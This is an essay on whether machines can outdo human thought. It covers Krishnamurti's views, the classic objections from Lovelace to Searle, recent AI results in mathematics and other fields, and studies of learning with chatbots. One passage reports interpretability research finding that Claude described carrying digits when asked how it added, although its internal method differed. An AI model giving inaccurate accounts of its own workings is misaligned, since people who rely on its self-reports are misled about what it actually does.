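At *The Future of Man*, a seminar held in New Delhi on 5 November 1981, a participant called Dr Kakkar, probably the psychoanalyst Sudhir Kakar, raised a different challenge. He said that greed and aggression are part of what distinguishes people from computers, and that anyone who tried to get rid of them would be trying to get rid of humanity. He preferred to make friends with such feelings and use them. Krishnamurti answered that people accept fear and greed as human nature because they are used to them, and that a human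 being "may be entirely different". That is possible, but he gave no example, while Kakkar was at least describing people as he found them. Kakkar also asked whether a non-biological entity might replace human beings. Krishnamurti replied "Perhaps" and returned to whether the human brain could change.

### What would be left to people

Krishnamurti said there were a few things a computer could not do, such as have sex or look at the evening star alone in the sky. In November 1981 he put the machine's share of human thinking at 95 per cent, without saying what the other 5 per cent was. He wavered about music. In 1958 he thought machines would probably compose, but in 1981 he said that a computer could not compose like Beethoven, though it would come close. The edited text in *The Way of Intelligence* keeps only the first half of the 1981 remark.

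When Krishnamurti said that a machine could not see the evening star, he must have meant that it could not see the star's beauty, since a camera can register the star more precisely than an eye. George Eliot's narrator would have agreed that only people can do this, but would have thought machines better off without the ability. Krishnamurti, however, did not believe that ordinary looking was beyond machines. In 1967 he complained that his memory of the previous day's sunset got in the way when he watched the light on the hills. In his view, only someone who looked without comparing would be doing something no machine could do.

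He called this kind of perception insight, and it was the exception he argued for at length. He said that it does not draw on memory, that it comes all at once, and that the person acts on it immediately. When Chandmal asked about the theory of relativity, Bohm said that Einstein had seen the need for it in a flash and then worked it out, partly by mechanical steps. Krishnamurti agreed. But Einstein had been puzzling over light since he was sixteen, about ten years before he published the theory, and the flash might never have come to someone who knew no physics. An idea that seems sudden may still depend on memory, because a person can reach it by steps they don't notice.

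At Brockwood Park, his school in England, on 24 June 1982, he argued that computer scientists were bound to fail because they wanted to create intelligence by studying and copying thought, and thought can never produce intelligence. In the conversation with Bohm, he had argued that a computer cannot have insight because the human mind that programs it is limited. This does not follow, since makers do not always pass on their own limits. Samuel's program, for example, learned to beat its author. Krishnamurti was not always so firm. When Bohm said that a computer could not be taught insight, Krishnamurti joked that perhaps it would manage it "when it reaches its peak".

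Chandmal asked how anyone would recognise insight, and why people should deny that a computer was conscious if it passed Turing's test and printed "I am conscious". Bohm answered that the full test for a human being was whether he had insight. Chandmal then asked how they would find out whether *he* had it. Krishnamurti first said that they could, then that they could find out only whether he had the potential, and later that one can observe it in oneself. He suggested asking whether a person's mechanical thinking ever stops, but agreed that a computer can stop too.

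Krishnamurti mostly describes insight by what it is not. It is not thought or memory, and it has nothing to do with time. If insight means whatever is not mechanical, then machines lack it by definition, and we learn nothing about actual machines from the claim. He did suggest one positive check. He said a person who has had an insight can support it with logic afterwards, and if that were impossible there would be "nothing there". This is sensible, but a machine can also produce a supporting argument. Compassion might be a better sign. In its notes to *Krishnamurti on Artificial Intelligence and Computers*, his foundation quotes him as saying that where there is compassion there is "supreme intelligence", unlike that of computers or thought. People can at least see whether someone treats them kindly, but a machine could treat them kindly too.

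An immediate answer is not necessarily true. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the answer most people see at once is wrong. Krishnamurti would have attributed that to habit, but then he needs a way to tell habit from insight, and one of his own examples makes this harder. At Brockwood he said that people should see the limits of thought as clearly as they see that a cobra is poisonous. Eighteen months earlier, he had said that the perception of a snake rests on centuries of conditioning.

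Chandmal asked Krishnamurti to program him to have insight, and then to give him at least a glimpse of it. Bohm told him that a computer would ask exactly that, and Chandmal said this confirmed his point, since he could operate only like a computer. "Therefore don't operate like a computer," said Krishnamurti, and they laughed. Chandmal had found a real difficulty, though, because by Krishnamurti's account any method he could follow would be another program. Later in the conversation, Bohm remarked that the human brain is infinite. Krishnamurti said he saw immediately that this was so, and that the brain was therefore not personal. When Chandmal asked for proof, Krishnamurti called the request mechanical.

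In 1982 Chandmal objected that people who listened to Krishnamurti and saw that thought was not intelligence, including himself, did not become intelligent. He felt a change when he was with Krishnamurti, but it vanished when he went out the door. Krishnamurti replied that this meant Chandmal had not seen it, and complained that he had been talking for sixty years and people did not see it. Zimbalist, who had been with him for about seventeen years, would not guarantee that she could explain it to Chandmal. If everyone who fails has by definition not seen, no failure can count against the teaching. But this record makes it hard to believe that the inquiry could rescue most of humanity from the effects of computers, whatever it had done for Krishnamurti.

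### Knowledge, rather than the machine

Chandmal's own fear was closer to that of Butler's professor. He told Krishnamurti in 1982 that companies would build computers superior to most people's brains because it was profitable, that nobody could stop them, and that the human mind would become obsolete, as in Darwin's theory of evolution. Krishnamurti agreed that this was a threat to the human race, but he did not usually think of the machine as a rival. When Chandmal called the spread of such technology evil in December 1980, Krishnamurti objected to the word. He said that the machine and we ourselves both come from knowledge, so knowledge is destroying us. In his view, a mind stuck in its opinions is already deteriorating, and the computer will only speed this up.

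His friend and biographer Pupul Jayakar said that the human mind as it now works was finished either way, because technology would take it over or freedom from the known would end it. Krishnamurti accepted that these were the alternatives. But in reasoning about knowledge, he overlooked the difference between where a thing comes from and what it does. Knowledge gave people both penicillin and nerve gas, and someone exposed to nerve gas should probably worry about the gas rather than the knowledge that produced it. Even if computers and human habits have the same source, computers might bring dangers that the habits alone never did.

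Editors have since made Krishnamurti sound more afraid of machines than he was. According to the transcript of the Brockwood recording, Krishnamurti Foundation staff heard him say that scientists would create an artificial intelligence better than our own, and that "our intelligence may use it to destroy the world". *The Way of Intelligence* contains an edited version of nearly the same conversation, in the chapter *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind*. The edited version says that scientists create an artificial intelligence like human intelligence, which is capable of destroying the world, and omits the people who might use it. The Krishnamurti Foundation also prints "Artificial intelligence is capable of destroying the world" as a line on its own in its selection of extracts.

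The book places that conversation at Rishi Valley on 30 December 1980, which is probably wrong. Zimbalist puts Krishnamurti in Madras that day, and in the recording he talks about seeing Chandmal at Saanen, the Swiss village where he spoke each summer. The 1982 date on the transcript fits much better.

Krishnamurti called thought a material process and could see almost no difference between the brain and a computer. This does not make him a believer in the computational theory of mind, which holds that to have a mind is to run the right kind of program, because he was talking about thought and believed there is more to the mind than thought. He was also describing a condition that people had fallen into, rather than what they have to be. On New Year's Day 1981, by Zimbalist's account, he spoke of "mind" as something beyond the brain and outside human thought, with no limits in space or time.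 He did not use these terms consistently, since in the conversation with Bohm he called the brain infinite.

His remedy depends on this immaterial side of the mind, because he treated every material process in a person as mechanical. If people are entirely material, then silence and insight are mechanical too, and nobody can escape mechanical thought. So someone who doubts that the mind has an immaterial side must give up either the remedy or the idea that everything material is mechanical.

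The second is easier to give up. A man who quarrels with his brother at every family dinner may learn to notice the anger coming and let it pass. He would have gained some of the freedom Krishnamurti wanted for him, and could have done so with an ordinary brain and some help from memory. If a material brain can learn to notice and interrupt its own habits, Krishnamurti's argument no longer gives a reason why a machine could not learn to do the same.

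## Can a machine outdo human thought? The objections and the evidence

Krishnamurti expected machines to do nearly everything that thought does, only better. Ada Lovelace in 1843, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson in 1949, and the philosophers J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle between 1961 and 1980 argued against this kind of prediction, some of them before he made it. Dreyfus thought computers would go on failing at some ordinary tasks, a claim that test results can count against. Searle was willing to suppose that a machine performed perfectly and denied only that it understood what it was doing, so test results have little bearing on his argument.

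### Lovelace: the engine originates nothing

Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her reasoning seems to be that a machine only carries out instructions people write, so people have already put in whatever comes out.

A person can tell a machine how to compute a result without knowing the result. Anyone can write the instruction to multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to 100, but nobody can find the 158 digits of the answer without doing the calculation. Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise for this reason. He added that a machine might learn, and that its teacher might then not know the steps it was following. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did learn, yet Samuel took Lovelace's side. In a 1960 reply to Wiener,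 he insisted that a machine has no will of its own and does nothing until someone tells it how to proceed.

Samuel's version is harder to answer because it concerns who sets the aim, and a case from August 2026 suggests that it still holds in part. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, described how a request about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, led Claude to a different result about the function that the hypothesis concerns. Claude did not solve the original problem, but it volunteered to write up its result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for that result, so Claude originated something in the sense that matters for outperforming people, although a person had chosen the question it started from.

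### Jefferson: a sonnet from felt emotion

Jefferson gave his lecture in June 1949, when newspapers were calling the new computers electronic brains. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He assumed that real poems come from feeling, and that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. John Clark's verse machine of 1845, which produced lines in correct metre but with meaning determined by chance, would have been a fair example of what he was ruling out.

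Turing answered that by Jefferson's standard, a person could be sure only of his own mind, since nobody can feel another person's emotions. In practice we judge other people by how they talk, so Turing imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet, for instance asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. He thought that if the machine gave sensible answers for long enough, Jefferson would be unlikely to keep calling it an easy contrivance.

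This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that the machine feels anything. Other people have brains and childhoods much like our own, which gives us an extra reason to credit them with feelings. In any case, Jefferson's condition concerns where a sonnet comes from rather than how good it is, so readers could prefer the machine's sonnets to Shakespeare's without proving Jefferson wrong.

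### Lucas: the statement a machine cannot prove

Lucas, who taught philosophy at Oxford, used the same theorem of Gödel's that David Bohm later used in his argument with Asit Chandmal. Lucas reasoned that any machine that proves statements of arithmetic works from a fixed set of axioms and rules. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such machine, a statement that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this statement". If the machine proved the statement, the statement would be false. So a machine that proves only truths can't prove it, which means the statement is true. But a person who follows this reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that, for any machine, a human mind can do something it cannot, and so minds are not machines.

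A person can see that if the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, then the statement is true. But the machine can prove this too. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that the axioms are consistent, and people cannot always tell. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

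Even if Lucas were right, he would have found only one peculiar task per machine that people can do and the machine can't. The same machine could still prove many theorems that no person could.

### Dreyfus: skill without rules

Only Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Heidegger, actually predicted failure. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people do not follow rules. An experienced driver sees at once what matters in a busy street, without going through a list. Dreyfus thought this ability depends on having a body, needs and an upbringing among other people. He also thought nobody could write it all down, because each rule needs another to settle when it applies. The rule "don't interrupt people who are talking" needs an exception for fires, and that exception needs another for candles. Since computers worked from explicit rules and facts, he expected them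 to fail at most of what people do easily.

Dreyfus wrote scornfully about chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. Thirty years later, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recalls, IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion. These defeats damaged his argument less than they seem to, because chess has fixed pieces and complete rules, so a machine can win by searching through huge numbers of positions. Dreyfus could say that the machine had won without acquiring the skill.

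A stronger reply is that computers no longer need people to write explicit rules for them. Whatever know-how a large language model has lies in the billions of numbers adjusted during its training. In a new edition of his book in 1992, Dreyfus accepted that networks which learn from examples escape his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as we do without our kind of body and needs. This can be tested, because if he was right, a learner without a body should get things wrong that any person finds obvious.

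### Searle: the Chinese Room

Searle asks us to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters and follows the rules to pass out other characters. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does just what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. His premises are that programs work only on the shapes of symbols, that minds deal in what symbols mean, and that shapes alone never supply a meaning.

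The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system. One brain cell doesn't understand English either, though the whole brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

We can't easily tell how much to trust our reaction to Searle's story. If a model uses 100 billion numbers for each word, a man working through it at one sum a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce one word. Our sense of what he would understand comes from thinking about people with ordinary books. This is a reason to doubt Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't refute him. Even if he is right, his argument can't comfort anyone who fears being surpassed, because it assumes from the start that the room answers every question as well as a person.

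| Objection | What the machine lacks | Does it deny that machines can outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843 | The power to originate | Only at invention and discovery |
| Jefferson, 1949 | Felt emotion | No |
| Lucas, 1961 | Sight of a truth it cannot prove | Only at one special task for each machine |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Bodily know-how | Yes, at most everyday skills |
| Searle, 1980 | Understanding | No |

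### Theorems

The people who gave the warnings named particular abilities that machines would take over, so their predictions can be checked. Machines could already calculate when Thornton and Butler wrote, and Deep Blue later showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion. Krishnamurti's example of a computer that found new theorems takes longer to check.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of the most expensive version of ChatGPT. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases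 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and the solution of a problem about infinite algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

The model also made mistakes. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. By then, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

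The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed six weeks later. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, a formula closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how far an estimate of the number of primes can go wrong. For example, Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes that there are 78,498 primes below a million, while a formula of Carl Friedrich Gauss's predicts about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, such errors can never grow much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

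On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had checked it in four ways. They confirmed that it used the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. They also ran two separate tools, which confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers, which accepted the proof.

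Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but it assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Mathematicians can't prove this from set theory's own axioms, because a second theorem of Gödel's rules out such a proof for any consistent system of this kind, so they take it on trust. Lucas's argument requires that people can see that a system is consistent where a machine can't, but here the people and the machines relied on the same assumption.

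Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credited it with a particular step in the argument and admitted that he had only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. So it best supports the claim that a gifted mathematician and a machine together can outdo everyone who had tried alone, while OpenAI's October manuscripts are better evidence about machines by themselves. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, although Datta notes that it still had gaps.

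It is less clear whether Claude had a new idea, which is the part of Lovelace's question that mathematicians care about most. They want concepts that explain why a statement is true, as well as a proof that it is. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis combined things people had already toyed with, but that the November proof seems at first glance to use quite different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the November proof is conceptual. Claude's own explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. According to Datta, one team has since cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, which should make the proof easier to study.

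Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That seems right for proving theorems, but knowing which theorems are worth proving is a different skill, which physicists have studied more closely.

### A day's work for a physicist

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert a day or less, and an expert from a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had web access and could write its own programs, got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they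 checked with the specialists, they found that the errors were in the human solutions.

One typical problem is to calculate when a certain quantity of information begins to leak out of a black hole in a four-dimensional universe. A published paper gives the calculation for five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that an expert would have spotted.

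GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 without web access, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that it has memorised large parts of the physics literature. That inference fits Krishnamurti's view that thought is the response of memory. But the model also had to adapt what it remembered to a case nobody had published, so recall alone doesn't explain the score.

The study's main limit is that its problems called for known methods, and none was a major open question. The researchers also ran each system only once, and some of the specialists had used AI while working out their answers, so those answers might have leaked. Chandra and colleagues add, from experience rather than measurement, that AI systems lack physicists' taste in problems. When asked to suggest new problems, the systems dwell on details that people find dull, and they are bad at switching to an easier problem that is just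 as interesting. In another test, *PHYRD* (2026), models must extend published theories to changed conditions. Its developers found that the remaining failures involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra errors.

### Poems, diagnoses and moral advice

Krishnamurti said in 1958 that machines would probably write poems. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested this in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024). They had ChatGPT imitate ten well-known poets, took the first poems it produced, and mixed them with real ones. When 1,634 participants guessed whether each poem was written by a person or by AI, they were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Other participants rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, though they gave a poem lower ratings if they were told AI had written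 it.

These readers were not experts, and Porter and Machery suspect that they liked the machine's poems because those poems were easier to understand. Some seem to have mistaken the difficulty of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Expert judgements of prose are stronger evidence. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had graduate-trained writers and AI models imitate prize-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the machine's when the models had been further trained on an author's complete works. The models were imitating existing authors, so the result doesn't show that they could develop a style of their own.

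Krishnamurti also expected the computer to outdo doctors at diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise. The system began with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each of which had a price, before giving a diagnosis. The best version was right in 85.5 per cent of cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent. The gap is large, though it overstates the machine's advantage, because the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and medical journals publish such cases because they are unusual.

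Language models can outperform people at identifying medical conditions and still not help the people who consult them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the public written medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those consulting the models often left out details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer.

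Philosophy is the hardest ability to check because philosophers don't agree on the right answers. Danica Dillion and colleagues came close to a test in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025). They showed Americans advice on moral dilemmas from a model and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure readers' approval, which flattering advice might also win.

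### Mugs, neon signs and other easy questions

If Dreyfus was right, machines without bodies should do worst at what every person can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a relevant test of 544 questions that are easy to explain and easy for people to answer. The researchers chose them partly because it is surprising when a leading model fails. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

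The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 96 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right about 85 per cent of the time (0.96⁴). But the drop still matters to anyone who relies on a machine all day.

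Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of vision, found something similar. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models failed 16 per cent of the items on all three attempts, and 61.8 per cent of the counting items.

This fits Dreyfus's prediction up to a point. Counting mugs is the sort of thing he had in mind, and people learn it by handling objects. But a body doesn't seem to be necessary for every judgement about space. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on the positions of objects in real scenes after something had moved. On questions such as which of two things is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 87.2 per cent. On questions that depended on judging a distance, the model was right 85.6 per cent of the time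 and people 71.3 per cent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but people were clearly not far ahead.

Dreyfus would also have expected machines to have trouble with another everyday skill, knowing what someone wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complains that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user was asking for. Understanding AI likewise raises the possibility that the ability to prove theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Dreyfus said that machines *could not* do such things, and scores in the high nineties make that difficult to defend. The evidence still supports a weaker claim,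 that machines do these things less dependably than their success at harder tasks would suggest.

### The same answer by another method

Krishnamurti took a computer's success at a mental task as a sign that people are mechanical too. That would follow only if the machine did the task the same way people do. A child adding 36 and 59 will probably add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9, making 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier version of Claude did this sum. One set of its internal features estimated the rough size of the total. Another determined only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, only 95 fits.

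The child and the model give the same answer, so correct sums alone could not reveal that they add differently. The model's own account would also have misled anyone who believed it. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as a schoolchild would. It had presumably learned that explanation from text that people wrote.

A machine's success at a task doesn't show that people do the task mechanically. But once a machine has written a poem that readers love, anyone who believed that only a being with feelings could do so must either drop that belief or grant that the machine has feelings. Most people drop the belief, as they did with chess, which many had thought a sign of deep intelligence until a machine won by searching through possible moves. That response is reasonable, but each time people repeat it, they have a shorter list of things that only a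 mind like ours could do.

Researchers can compare processes more directly by looking at the details of behaviour. For *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained an existing language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, the new model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the theories psychologists had designed for that purpose. Its internal activity also came to match recordings of human brain activity more closely, although Binz and colleagues had not trained it to do that.

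Critics doubt that Centaur behaves as people do. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur often kept picking the answers people had given in the original experiment. It seems to have learned what people choose in these experiments but not why, though such a model can still be useful for prediction.

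Comparisons with the brain have a similar weakness. Researchers typically show the same sentences to a language model and to people in a scanner, fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal numbers, and test the formula on sentences they had held back. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all of the predictable brain activity in one set of recordings. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed those recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found that the held-back sentences often came from the same passages as the sentences used to fit the formula. Brain activity recorded a few seconds apart is similar whatever a person is reading, so a measure based only on how close together in time two sentences were did better than the language models. When the researchers held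 back whole passages instead, simple features such as a sentence's length and its place in the passage accounted for much of the remaining match.

Mistakes may be better evidence than correct answers that a model solves a problem the way people do, because there are many ways to go wrong. In *FlowBench*, people who misjudged which object was nearer after something had moved always gave the answer that had been right before the movement, evidently because they had failed to update their picture of the scene. If a model made the same mistake on the same questions, and stopped making it under the conditions that help people, it would be fair to suspect that the model tracks the scene in something like the way people do.

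## Does handing over thinking weaken the mind?

Machines can change the people who rely on them without thinking as people do, or even thinking very well. The atrophy claim holds that people's minds weaken when machines do their thinking for them. Writers have made three versions of this claim, and each needs its own evidence.

The 1847 notice in the *Primitive Expounder* included the worry that pupils would get answers from a machine and never learn to calculate. Krishnamurti worried about adults who could already think, and expected their brains to wither if they had only entertainment to occupy them. Butler's second Erewhonian writer and Eliot's narrator expected humanity to grow feeble over many generations. Never learning long division is different from losing the ability to do it, and we can't infer much about later generations' brains from either.

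Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for what the pupil and the accountant do. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) defines it as using physical actions or outside tools to reduce the mental demands of a task, so a shopping list counts. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes offloading a task from offloading practice. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet offloads a task, because somebody needs the total, while a pupil who has a chatbot do her fractions offloads practice, because her teacher already knows the answers and set the work only to give her practice.

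### "The Machine Stops"

The English novelist E. M. Forster gave the fullest picture of dependence on machines in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". Everyone lives alone in a small underground room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, hot baths and conversation with distant friends at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, hardly ever leaves her room. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and begs her to visit him in person. When she does, he tells her that he has climbed to the surface without permission. He had to train by walking up and down outside his room until he recovered the meaning of "near" and "far".

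In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people gradually become helpless without choosing to. Each year the workers know their own jobs on the Machine better and their neighbours' jobs less, until no one understands the whole. A fashionable lecturer tells people to "beware of first-hand ideas". Then the music develops strange gasps, the bathwater begins to stink and the beds fail to appear. People complain to a committee and get used to each fault. Eventually the apparatus that mends the Machine needs repair, and nobody can fix it. When the Machine stops, everyone underground dies, and only some exiles on the surface survive.

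In a 1944 essay, Forster named Butler's *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him, and said he liked the way it muddled the actual with the impossible. He described "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early utopias. The story's ending resembles the professor's thought experiment in *Erewhon*, in which all machines vanish and humanity dies out in six weeks. But the professor feared machines because they were improving, while Forster's people die because their Machine is breaking down and they can't repair it.

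"The Machine Stops" exaggerates the effect of comfort. The adults in the story are weak partly because the authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong. Forster's most useful idea is that people may not notice what they have lost while the machine still works. Researchers can check this by letting people use AI for a while and then taking it away.

### Pupils who never learn

Pupils have used pocket calculators since the 1970s, which has given researchers a way to test the worry of 1847. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, one pooling 79 classroom studies and the other 54. Both found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, who published the larger one in 1986, found an exception in fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has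 to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can do that too.

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots on nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) describes the four sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam alone. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot, and a third group had a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers.

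Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the books-only group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher during practice and about the same in the exam. The students with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so they had not noticed the loss, as Forster would have expected. The trial covered one subject in one school and measured learning only on the day. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time, so some students may have done badly because they copied its mistakes.

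In a later set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a chatbot for the first dozen problems. It was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for those who had never had it. Copied mistakes can't explain the gap, because the chatbot had the correct answers from the start.

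That gap is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who couldn't solve the easy early problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying from it. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent right, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent. These two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they may have differed in other ways because participants chose how to use the chatbot.

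Missed practice could explain much of the difference, since ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people without a chatbot had just worked through a dozen problems, while many of the others had been reading answers. Motivation seems to matter too. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and those who had asked for answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, against 7 per cent in the group without AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, but the participants may just have been annoyed at losing the chatbot.

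Other students learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The difference is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The typical effect in trials of educational programmes is 0.10 standard deviations.

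A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, which could be chance. Some students also broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the original gain. Students who had used AI to explain things kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays, but their later unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

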